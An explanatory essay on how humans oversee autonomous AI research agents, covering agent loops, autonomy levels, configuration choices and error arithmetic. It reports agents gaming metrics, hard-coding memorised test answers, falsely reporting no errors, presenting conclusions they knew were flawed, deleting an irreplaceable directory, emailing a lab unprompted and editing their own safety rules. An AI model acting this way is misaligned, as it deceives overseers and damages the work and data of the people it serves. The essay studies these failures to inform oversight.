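# Human oversight of autonomous AI research agents, and what is at risk when it is removed

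## What research agents are and where a human can stand

An AI research agent is an AI model that does research work, such as running experiments, analysing data or searching the literature. It uses software tools in a loop, choosing each action based on the result of the last. Most current agents run on large language models, the same kind of AI that powers chatbots. Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent also runs commands, edits files and queries databases, sometimes hundreds of times for a single request. A person can approve each action, watch them as they happen, or come back when the work is done.

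A scientist can give a dataset and a research objective to Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, in the evening and have three or four reports to read in the morning. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe runs of up to 12 hours, in which the system executed an average of 42,000 lines of code and read an average of 1,500 papers. For one run they supplied measurements of small molecules from mouse brains and asked which metabolic changes might explain why cooling protects the brain from injury. Kosmos checked that the groups were balanced, decided that the measurements needed a logarithmic transformation before any statistical test, and concluded that cooling most affected the building blocks of DNA and RNA. This closely matched a human analysis of the same data that had not yet been published. Kosmos also ruled out a second explanation, which the human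 team had not done. The dataset could not settle that question because it contained the levels of molecules at one moment and no rates.

The person who reads the report in the morning has to find that last problem alone. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and could support 79.4%. They could support 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis, but only 57.9% of those that combined analysis and literature into an interpretation. In the company's launch announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) warn that longer runs are more likely to lead Kosmos to spurious correlations, and say that the company therefore often runs it several times on the same objective.

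### The agent loop

A run like this is a fairly simple loop, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software around the model, known as the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on what the agent may do without asking, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which produces either a final message to the user, ending the loop, or a request for a tool call, meaning one action outside its own text, such as running a script on the dataset. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back, so the model's next response can build on the result.

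The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions, so the model never touches the dataset directly. A person can approve or refuse a tool call after the model requests it and before the harness executes it. The harness can wait for that decision or proceed without it. It can also limit the damage in advance. For example, Codex runs its own command tool inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, but the sandbox does not cover tools that users connect from elsewhere.

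The harness also manages memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. This can cause small errors that nobody is there to notice. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had Codex produce five research papers from start to finish. In three of the five runs, after the history was shortened, the agent mistook an old message telling it to resume for a new one and gave itself up to 260 extra seconds.

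### Kinds of research agent

Research agents differ mainly in how much of a project they take on. The narrowest kind runs an experiment loop in machine learning. Karpathy (2026), an AI researcher, published a well-known example called autoresearch. The agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains it for five minutes, keeps the change only if the result improved, and starts again. The person writes the agent's instruction file instead of editing the code. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy left the agent running for two days, and it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together these sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Others have since used the design outside model training. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), for example, applies it to retrieving telecom support tickets.

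An experiment loop has a number to improve, while a data analyst such as Kosmos usually has only a question and must decide what would count as an answer. Literature researchers search for papers, read them and report what they found, now often as parts of larger systems. The original Kosmos gave its reading to a separate literature agent. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, in which a user can ask for ten literature searches at once and the agent can send an email a day later if relevant new papers appear.

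The broadest kind of research agent carries a project from idea to paper. In Fujimura's study, the human set only a broad area, societal problems that open data can help explain. The agent wrote at least 15 candidate questions per run, picked one within 33 to 72 minutes, ran the study on a laptop and wrote the paper. One paper asked whether satellite data help to match wetlands with similar water regimes. A second model criticised the leading candidate questions, and a third re-ran the finished study and reviewed the draft. The agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before each draft, and the logs contain no research advice from a human. AI reviewers from two other companies judged the papers to be at or near the level of a conference workshop. Of two similar systems, *ScientistTwo* (2026) starts from a scientific problem that the user supplies, and *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026)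 starts from only a field of study.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how a person can be involved in an agent's work. A human is *in the loop* if the agent must wait for that person's approval before it acts. Requiring approval for every consequential action is called step-by-step approval. A human is *on the loop* if the agent acts by itself while the person watches and can interrupt. A human is *out of the loop* if the person sees only the result, as with the overnight Kosmos run. The product setting that most affects which of these applies is auto-approve, which lets the agent act without a person accepting each action.

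These definitions fit some ordinary cases poorly. Someone who clicks "approve" on every request without reading it is in the loop by definition, because the agent waits for the click. But that person would approve a harmful command as readily as a harmless one. For catching mistakes, this is no better than auto-approve, and it may be worse because the log will record that a person signed off. It seems best to use "in the loop" to describe the arrangement, and to treat whether the person notices anything as a separate empirical question.

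Someone who approves a plan but none of the steps is in the loop for the plan, and on or out of the loop for everything after it. Approving the plan doesn't cover most of the agent's choices, because the agent picks each action in light of the last result. A reasonable plan for the mouse-brain data might have been to compare the groups and look for the most affected molecules. A person approving that plan would not have learned about the logarithmic transformation, or about the explanation that the data could not rule out. Some systems place the human between approving only the plan and approving every step. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), scientists steer which hypotheses to pursue, and the agent handles the work inside each "hypothesis branch".

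A person who reviews the finished paper is in the loop for publication, which requires their decision, but out of the loop for the run itself, because by then the agent has already run its code, spent its budget and sent any messages.

The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and university collaborators, shows how much that decision can matter. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that no human modified any of the three papers they submitted to a workshop, one of which scored above the average acceptance threshold. But the team also "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage". They note that without the filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others and at a higher total cost. This fairly defends the claim that the AI wrote the papers, but one success in three submissions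 is not an estimate of how often the system succeeds, because people had already removed the weaker work. Fujimura proposes separating three decisions: who sets the research area, who picks the question and who selects the results to report. For The AI Scientist, humans set the area and selected the results. Fujimura set only the area and reported every run, although he decided to count the pilot run after seeing its result, which he discloses as a deviation from his plan.

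### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a finer scale, with five levels, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the role left to the user. Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to sort companies' agents by risk, traces the idea back to a ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea machines. Feng and colleagues illustrate every level with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

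| Level | User's role | What happens with the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's views on the plan, the sources and the direction. The user can comment or pause the work. |
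| 4 | Approver | The agent shows its plan without asking for comments and chooses its own datasets. It stops for a login it lacks or an action that needs a signature. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent goes from request to finished report alone. The user can read the activity log and press an off-switch. |

The approver at level 4 is in the loop only for actions that trigger a request, and Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. They also ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" at this level. Level 5 covers both an observer who follows the log, ready to stop the agent, and one who is asleep. The first is on the loop and the second is out of it. While the observer sleeps, the agent is on an unattended run, which is a run of many steps during which no person approves actions or watches them happen.

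Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. One exception they allow is an agent in a closed environment, where its actions cannot affect the outside world. Much data analysis comes close to this, since an agent working on a copy of a dataset can do little direct harm, though its conclusions can still affect the outside world if somebody believes the report.

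Their definition of "user" also includes other AI systems, so a level alone does not show whether a human is present. In Fujimura's runs, a second agent started the research agent, resumed it after interruptions and passed on the review. The human would have decided any request for permission, as an approver would, but none came. In practice, the human set up the runs and learned of the results.

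### Autonomy is separate from capability

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's place on the five levels of autonomy is separate from how capable it is. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. In their example, the model, tools and computer stay the same at all five levels, and only the user's role changes.

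Several existing systems can work with or without a human. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) used a development version of their system as an assistant on a paper that a conference on artificial life accepted, after limited human edits and checks. They also ran the system with full autonomy on machine learning problems. *DiscoveryAgent* and PaperClaw can also work with a scientist or alone. In Codex, the user can even change the approval mode partway through a conversation. The harness then adds a message with the new rules to the prompt, and the same model carries on. Kosmos has moved toward more human involvement. White and colleagues recall that the old version took one prompt and then worked for days, whereas the new one discusses the approach with its user and responds to feedback. Its builders changed much else at the same time, so the comparison is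 less clean, but a system can clearly improve while involving its user more.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "agent", which has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which makes independence part of the definition. Anthropic defines them as systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools, which it can do even if a person approves every tool call.

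Still, how autonomous a deployment is depends partly on the model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment that the model, the user and the product all shape. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, sometimes stops to ask a question when it could have continued, and many users move from approving actions to watching and interrupting as they gain experience. Two models with the same settings might therefore require different amounts of work from their users.

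The test of autonomy proposed by Feng and colleagues also depends on capability. It first runs the agent without help, then adds human involvement step by step until the agent passes, and assigns the level at which it succeeds. An agent that passes alone counts as level 5. But the test measures how much help an agent needs, and a hospital or laboratory could still require a signature for every action by a level 5 agent. For oversight, the level that matters is the one at which the agent is actually used.

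## What is decided before an agent runs

An agent's configuration is everything someone sets before a run that shapes what the agent does during it. It includes the model, the goal and its metric, the standing instructions, any persona, memory files, tools and network access, the permission mode, the safeguards, and the budget with its stopping rule. Some of these take pages of text, while others are a single word in a settings file that the user may never have opened.

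### The elements of a configuration

The choice of model affects how well the agent does all of its work. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gave 18 models the same instruction file and task, to train a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. After 24 hours, the best run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 3,010, while the best by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had only reached 3,234. The models mostly had similar ideas, but weaker ones often rejected an idea after one run, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against it. A user who picks a weaker model may therefore end up with a list of "failed" ideas that would have worked.

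The goal is what the user wants, and the metric is the number the agent tries to improve. An agent can improve the metric without getting closer to the goal. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents small prediction tasks, each with a planted shortcut that raised the score on the visible test data but was useless on new data. In one task, the training and test data shared sources, such as individual users or devices, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. When the instructions asked only for a better score, the agents exploited the shortcuts in 60.2% of runs. Calling the lookup cheating seems a bit harsh, since those instructions didn't rule it out. But adding a written rule against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only to 54.0%, so users can't rely on a warning to make up for a bad metric.

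The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model keeps throughout the run, controls what the agent may change, what it should record and when it should ask. Research agents often get many of these instructions from a separate text file that they read at the start. A factual error in that file can affect every later decision. Prime Intellect's file slightly overstated how much results varied by chance, and an agent that believed the figure could have dismissed real gains as noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and those runs tended to get the best results.

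A persona is a character, outlook or set of beliefs that someone assigns to the agent. OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent running on a computer and lets people message it through chat apps, stores the persona in a file called SOUL.md. According to Bau Lab's *Self-Adapting AI Agents on OpenClaw*, this file covers the agent's personality, values and communication style. A persona that is amusing in a chat may do harm once the agent can act. MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on a volunteer software developer, had such a file.

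Memory files carry notes from one run to the next, so they can carry over mistakes and unwanted hints. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Code and Codex on a task where every run had to start from an empty program. Claude Code twice saved unrequested notes addressed to "future runs on this repo". The notes had no effect only because the researchers never reused a run's folder.

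An agent's tools and network access determine what it can reach, which is often more than the person setting it up expects. During the same study, a Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through the project's shared version history. An assistant called Mira at the Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, had email access and emailed everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop. Prime Intellect blocked all network traffic except to the model.

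The permission mode decides which actions need approval and who or what gives it. A user who only wants fewer interruptions can remove other limits by mistake. Askarbekuly and colleagues turned off approval in both Codex and Claude Code. The Codex setting still confined the agent's edits to its workspace, but the Claude Code setting, "dangerously-skip-permissions", gave the agent unattended access to files and the command line.

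Safeguards are limits that hold whatever the agent decides, such as a read-only file or a separate check on the results. They can fail by covering only the problems the designer thought of. In Prime Intellect's earlier runs, some models gamed a statistical test by choosing the number of samples. The company now requires eight training runs for each claimed record, with random seeds the agent can't change, and a fixed program checks the average.

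The budget limits the time, money or number of attempts, and the stopping rule determines when the run ends. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, set a budget of about 200 experiments for each of three runs, which ended after 232, 228 and 201. The outer program started no new session once the count reached 200, but it did not interrupt a session already under way. The extra experiments cost little, but they would be expensive if each took a day on a large computing cluster.

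### Autoresearch

In Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, a person makes most of these decisions by writing an instruction file, program.md. The agent edits train.py, which contains a small language model and its training code. After each edit, the agent trains the model for five minutes and checks the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on. It undoes the edit unless the loss fell. It can repeat this about 100 times a night.

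In program.md, Karpathy forbids the agent to edit prepare.py, which supplies the data and computes the loss, or to pause and ask whether it should continue. A guide by the software company Verdent points out that he also included judgments of taste, telling the agent to reject a tiny gain that makes the code ugly and to accept any deletion that doesn't reduce performance.

In one overnight run, the agent carried out 126 experiments and lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697, about 2.8%. It began by applying several improvements from an earlier run, so not all of the gain was new.

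A researcher doing this by hand would look at each result and decide whether it was real, whether it justified the extra code and whether to carry on. Karpathy settled all of this in advance. The agent accepts a lower loss as an improvement after a single training run, weighs it against the rule about ugly code, and always carries on. The five-minute limit ends only each experiment, and the series runs until a person interrupts it, although Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, credits the file with a stopping criterion. The main decision left to make overnight is what to try next, and the agent makes it.

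If the metric is weak, an overnight run can log many gains that are partly luck. In an early run, the agent changed the random seed, an arbitrary number that affects the model's starting values, from 42 to 137, and kept the change because the loss fell. The training method was no better, and the new seed did not help in a later run. Other lucky gains are harder to spot. If an agent tries 100 changes that make no real difference, some will lower the loss by chance, and the agent will keep them. The blogger adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, quotes Karpathy on gains that did not carry over between sessions: "These things are fragile." Karpathy also acknowledged the risk of overfitting, which here means tuning the model to the quirks of one set of validation data. Luck can't explain all the gains, though, since the 20 changes from his two-day run also sped up the training of a larger model.

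An agent could mislead the person more seriously if nothing stops it from changing the time limit on training. According to notes on the code by charleslow, the lines that end training after five minutes are in train.py, which the agent may edit. An agent that extended the training time would probably get a lower loss, and the person would wake up to a log of improvements that came from longer training.

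Askarbekuly and colleagues used an autoresearch loop to build software that identifies recited Quran verses from an imperfect transcript. Claude Code and Codex each had three runs with the same instructions. Codex ended with an average error score of 0.007, against 0.078 for Claude Code, but it had written between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into each program, largely as memorised answers to individual test recordings. The instructions did not forbid this, and the error report included the correct answers. Anyone who read only the scores would have greatly overestimated Codex's lead.

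For a second round, the researchers held back some recordings as a hidden test, told both agents about it, removed the answers from the error report and isolated the runs from each other. The memorising stopped, but it isn't clear which of the four changes stopped it. Codex was still better at finding and separating verses in the hidden recordings, with an error of 0.085 against 0.121 for the other agent. Its underlying method was therefore good, though memorised answers had made it look better than it was in the first round.

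An agent can also break a prohibition that is in its instruction file. Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adapted autoresearch to look for a better way to combine 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The instructions limited the agent to tuning one method: "Do not try to combine with other methods." But they also encouraged the agent to combine earlier near-misses or try something more radical if it ran out of ideas, and in all three runs it moved away from the original method.

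Drifting from the instructions did not always lead to worse results. Shin tested the results on data from later years, which were not in the agent's files, and two of the three runs beat a simple average of the forecasts. The better of these had strayed a long way from the instructions. The run that stayed closest to the instructions had beaten the average by 19% during the search, but did 9% worse than the average on the later data.

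### Comparison with older automated machine learning

Kahn reports that some critics saw autoresearch as a rediscovery of AutoML, the automated search for good model designs and settings that companies such as Google and Microsoft have used for years. Karpathy replied that one well-known older method was far weaker, because autoresearch has "an *actual* LLM writing arbitrary code" and learning from previous experiments. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) frames the dispute as a question of what the agent changes, since an agent that only adjusts numbers within a fixed design adds little to the older tools. Karpathy has acknowledged that many, though not all, of the agent's changes were of this sort.

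Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared classical algorithms with LLM agents on Karpathy's task, giving each method 24 hours of training time and three repeats. The classical algorithms could adjust 14 settings, and the best of them reached an average loss of 0.9768. An agent that could adjust only those settings reached 0.9904, worse than picking values at random (0.9873). An agent that could edit the code did much better, reaching 0.9814 with a mid-sized open model and 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6.

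Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agent still falls short of the best older method, but when the agent uses Opus 4.6, the gap is only 0.0002. That is far less than the variation between repeats, so the result looks more like a tie. Newer models may well have overtaken the older method, since Claude Fable 5 did much better than the earlier Opus 4.8 in Prime Intellect's runs.

The bigger difference for oversight is that a person has to rule out more with an agent than with an older tool. An older tool can only choose from the settings and ranges on its list, but an agent that writes arbitrary code can also change the timer or write memorised answers into the program unless something stops it.

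### Who sets the configuration

Several parties share these decisions. The model developer influences how the agent behaves when its instructions don't specify what to do. In the first round of the Quran task, Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and Codex ran 16 to 30, although three runs each are too few to show a lasting difference. The product maker writes the harness and decides which permission modes exist. An organisation can restrict the models, data and networks its staff use, and the user usually supplies the goal and task instructions.

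Sometimes the agent changes its own configuration. OpenClaw agents can edit all the text files that define them, including SOUL.md and an operating manual that contains their safety rules. After a week of such edits, the file a person originally wrote may no longer explain what the agent does. Flux, one of the agents in and around the Bau Lab, got its initial setup through a conversation with another agent instead of from a human.

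Users choose some settings deliberately and inherit others as defaults that somebody else picked. ARIS, a ready-made research workflow for agents, has one setting that makes the agent wait for confirmation when it selects something, and another that makes it pause after each round of review. Both are off by default, so someone who installs ARIS and types in a topic could get a largely unattended run without deciding to. Another workflow, on the site skills.cat, includes an instruction not to ask for permission and the statement that "The human is asleep or busy", which the agent receives even if the user is at the screen.

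People also inherit defaults by copying each other's files. Shin's instructions include a "NEVER STOP" paragraph adapted from Karpathy's. Shin added the experiment budget as a limit, which suggests a deliberate choice, but many users would probably have copied the paragraph unchanged.

A default is a choice made by someone who usually knew nothing about the user's project, and a product maker can change it in a later version. The settings file looks the same whether the user considered an option or never saw it, so anyone who will later need to know which happened should record the reasons for the settings before the run.

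## Why unattended runs raise the stakes of configuration

A bad metric or a careless instruction can spoil a run whether or not anyone is watching. The argument that it matters more when nobody is watching has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The configuration influences every step of a run.
2. Later steps build on earlier ones.
3. A person who approves each step can notice that the run is heading in a bad direction and correct it.
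4. An unattended run lacks that correction.
5. So more depends on the configuration being right.

How much unattended runs raise the stakes of configuration depends on how much a person would have corrected. If people approving steps would catch half of all bad directions, removing their review doubles the number that reach the final report, but if they would catch none, removing it changes nothing, however much the configuration matters.

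### Testing the premises on research

Remarks in an agent's configuration can steer it even when nobody meant them as orders. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent's long search for new neural network designs. Partway through, a person amended the agent's research brief to ask for bolder ideas and added five example directions. The agent's later hypotheses included adaptations of all five.

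Not every part of the configuration influences every step. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents failed to make good use of some of their instructions after the harness had shortened their history. Written instructions can therefore lose their influence during a long run. Settings that the harness enforces, such as a spending limit or a blocked network, still apply at every step, whatever the model has lost from its history.

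There is good evidence that later steps build on earlier ones. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about a research question and had each agent fit ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, using earlier results to decide what to try next. After the first round, the two sides had nearly identical results, so a reviewer who checked only that round would have found almost nothing to object to. The gap then widened round by round, and widened again when each agent chose one model to report. The agents' notes suggest how this happened. Two agents found much the same negative link between immigration and support for the welfare state. The one with the anti-immigration persona took it as evidence, while the one with the pro-immigration persona suspected that differences between countries explained it and set out to adjust for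 them.

Plain mistakes also lead to further mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, these figures rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. Some of this difference probably arises because agents make many mistakes on hard tasks, even when one mistake doesn't cause the next.

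Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed that complication by inserting errors into a model's history. The task was only to look up numbers and keep a running total. Models that answered directly made more new mistakes when their history contained more old ones, but models that reasoned before answering did not. Current agents mostly use reasoning models, so they may be less prone to this problem. But they still have to work with the files that earlier steps left. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of a missing filter in an early database query. Every later step uses the resulting table as if it were correct, so the final results can agree with each other and all be wrong.

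It is harder to establish whether a person would notice and correct a bad direction. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system that takes research from idea to paper in 23 stages, and compares several schedules of human guidance on ten machine learning topics. Without guidance, 2 of 8 valid papers scored high enough for acceptance, compared with 5 of 10 with an intervention at every stage and 7 of 8 with guidance at six chosen stages. With so few papers, chance could explain much of the difference between the last two schedules.

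One of the topics was how best to test a model when data are scarce. In the run without guidance, all eight testing methods produced results of zero. An automatic check flagged this, but the system continued and wrote a paper. The paper passed a check for invented numbers because the zeros were real measurements. In the guided run, the guidance included an instruction to confirm that the methods gave different results, and the system could compare them in its paper.

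However, a script provided the guidance in these experiments, so they show that a well-timed correction can rescue a run, but not that a person would have thought of it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), in which one person worked with a team of agents, provides better evidence that people notice problems. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person often spotted problems that required scientific judgment or looking at the plots. The person rarely made the fix, so their more important contribution was noticing the problem.

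Schwartz (2026), in *Vibe physics*, had a similar experience while supervising Claude through a theoretical physics calculation that took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. Schwartz discovered that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of finding the actual errors. When asked to check again, Claude reported no further errors even though some remained. Schwartz and the person on the X-ray team both found problems by examining results. Their experiences support reviewing results more strongly than approving commands one at a time, since a command can look fine when the plot it produces does not.

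Without a person to correct its mistakes, an agent may report a conclusion that it knows is flawed. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks without human intervention. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a critical flaw in its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. In one run, the agent knew that its baseline, the method it was comparing against, was broken. It didn't make the one-line fix, and it opened the abstract with a claim that depended on the comparison. An AI judge made these assessments, and Fei and colleagues have less confidence in this category than in failures that leave a clear trace in the code. The study also had no comparison group with a person present. Still, a person reading the agent's notes would have had a good chance of stopping many of these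 reports, because the agent had already written down the problem.

An agent's environment can sometimes substitute for human oversight. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. Science agents tended to miss their mistakes and leave them unfixed. Leaving a programming run unattended may therefore do less harm than leaving a research run unattended. But tests only catch the errors they check for. If the person who set up the run chose the wrong test, the agent can pass it without having done the task correctly, so unattended runs raise the stakes of configuration even for software.

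### Separate slips

An agent that takes a thousand steps has a thousand chances to slip, for example by deleting the wrong file. Suppose that each step is harmful with probability p, and that a reviewer catches a share c of the harmful steps. Each step then has a probability p(1 − c) of being harmful and getting through. The chance that at least one harmful step gets through in a run of N steps is:

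1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^N

If each of 1,000 steps independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one harmful step goes uncaught is 63% without a reviewer. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful steps lowers that chance only to 58%, while one who catches 89% lowers it to 10%.

These percentages are only illustrations. The value of p is invented, and the two catch rates come from tests in which human or automated reviewers had to stop planted commands. Research errors may be harder to catch, since a poor choice of control variable is less obvious than a command that deletes a folder. The higher catch rate is for auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which a model screens actions. The software developer Simon Willison points out that auto mode would still have missed 11% of the cases.

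A more reliable agent reduces risk in the same way as a better reviewer, because the risk at each step is p(1 − c). If p falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the chance of a harmful step in an unreviewed run of 1,000 steps drops from 63% to about 10%, the same as with the good reviewer. Sinha and colleagues use this formula without a reviewer to show why small gains in accuracy matter so much. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 690 steps without an error. At 99.99%, that rises to about 6,900 steps. Approving every step may therefore become less useful against slips as models improve, at least in runs of the same length.

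The formula also assumes that slips are independent, which the figures from Rahman and colleagues contradict. If the same number of slips come in clusters, more runs will be clean and the bad runs will be worse. A reviewer's misses can cluster too. A reviewer who doesn't know that a folder holds the only copy of some data will miss the danger every time it comes up.

### A bias that every run shares

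A flaw in the configuration is a different problem, because it can push every run in the same direction. Suppose an agent is estimating a quantity, and a badly chosen measure makes its answers too high by b on average. Individual runs also scatter around that average with a standard deviation of σ. If someone averages M independent runs, the expected squared error is:

b² + σ²/M

Averaging shrinks the scatter because errors in opposite directions cancel, but it leaves the bias, which is the same in every run. With b = 2 and σ = 4, the expected squared error is 4 + 16 = 20 for a single run. For the average of 100 runs it is 4 + 0.16 = 4.16, and more runs cannot bring it below 4.

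The extra runs can also make the wrong answer more convincing to anyone who judges it by how well the runs agree. The average of 100 runs has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the bias of 2 is five times as large as the apparent uncertainty. Running Kosmos several times on the same objective, as its makers do, is a sensible protection against chance correlations, but it can't reveal that the objective was poor.

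Both kinds of error occur in practice. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, collected nearly 5,000 unattended analyses of three datasets. Runs with the same model and persona often disagreed, which is scatter. Changing the model or the persona also shifted the whole distribution of results, which repeating runs with one setting would not have corrected. The formula does not give the size of each part in a typical run.

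Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give a reason to worry less about bias. They split models' errors into bias and variance on tasks that included science questions and programming. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Combining several attempts reduced that share. If long research runs also fail mainly through variance, repeating them and combining the results would solve much of the problem.

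It isn't clear that this carries over to a bad configuration. The main tests had known correct answers and the prompts asked for them, so nobody had given the models a mistaken goal. The models were also from 2025. Variance can make up a growing share of the error while the bias stays just as large. Some outcomes also can't be averaged. If one run deletes a folder, a second run won't bring it back.

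A person present during a single run can notice that the measure is wrong and change it, a correction the other 99 runs can't provide. The main dispute is over how often that would happen.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that approval would not catch the bias in a run whose steps each look reasonable, as they may in a biased run. Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer check the 160 analyses their agents reported for major methodological errors, and 86% passed. Human experts, unaware that an AI had done the work, reviewed 40 of them in groups of three, and 78% were passed by a majority of their group. Yet agents with opposing personas had often reached opposing conclusions. On immigration, for example, an analyst can count the migrants living in a country or those arriving each year. Both are defensible, but the first tended to give negative results and the second positive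 ones. A person asked to approve either choice would have little reason to refuse. Bertran and colleagues cite a related result from statistical theory, that repeatedly exploring one dataset can lead to overfitting even when no single step seems unsound.

These reviewers saw only a summary of one finished analysis. Someone who followed the whole run would have seen the agent fit 100 models, and might have noticed that it kept doubting unwelcome results and accepting welcome ones. But they would have had to compare many steps to notice this, and step-by-step approval only requires judging the next one. The objection therefore seems mostly right for this kind of bias. The configuration matters a great deal, but it would matter almost as much if somebody approved every step.

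The objection is weaker when a step does direct damage. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it found. It then finished the task, and the benchmark scored the run as a success. Every step was reasonable given what the agent knew, but the directory held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks of computation. A researcher who knew what was in it would have refused immediately. Approval is most useful when the person knows something relevant that the agent doesn't and can tell from the request what is about to happen.

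Another objection is that configuration can also lower the stakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the product asks by default before every file change and shell command, which makes it impractical to start a large task and walk away. Turning off the permission checks avoids this, but Anthropic advises doing so only in an isolated environment. Good isolation can prevent a lot of harm. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, none necessary for the task and 75% irreversible. Most were destructive operations on files, data or databases, which would matter far less if the agent had access only to a copy.

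This is a good reason to limit access, but somebody has to choose the limits before the run, so the configuration still matters. Limiting access also does little to make an agent's conclusions true. AutoResearchClaw ran its experiments in a container with the network switched off, and it still produced the paper full of zeros. In one of the tasks used by Fei and colleagues, the agent was supposed to learn from data how to solve a type of equation. The task's documentation gave the exact solution to one example, so the agent submitted that formula without reading the training data and got almost no error. Isolation would not have helped, because the answer was in the materials the agent was meant to use.

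Agents can also stop and ask, which would restore some of the correction that unattended runs lack when it's most needed. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, the kind of decision a researcher would want to make. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

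An agent can ask only about problems it recognises. In the runs studied by Rahman and colleagues, agents caught their own first mistake only about one time in seven when nothing had visibly broken. Fei and colleagues add that if an agent never considers a second hypothesis, its records contain nothing to compare with the first. A person might think of the missing hypothesis, but the agent won't ask about it. The configuration can also turn questions off, as Karpathy's instruction file does, and a question asked while the user is asleep would leave the agent waiting until morning. An agent's ability to ask is therefore most useful when the person who set up the run has allowed questions and arranged for somebody to answer them.

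The last objection is that whoever approves the steps often wrote the configuration and may share its blind spots. A researcher who chose a misleading metric will probably be pleased to see it improve. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, gives examples of agents noticing what their operator had missed. Two agents reported that a checking program supplied by the operator still had unfilled placeholders and crashed. Another found that two of the benchmark files were identical. In two of four cases where agents gamed a score, they disclosed the trick in their own reports before the operator found it. The operator could have learned more from reading those reports than from approving each command.

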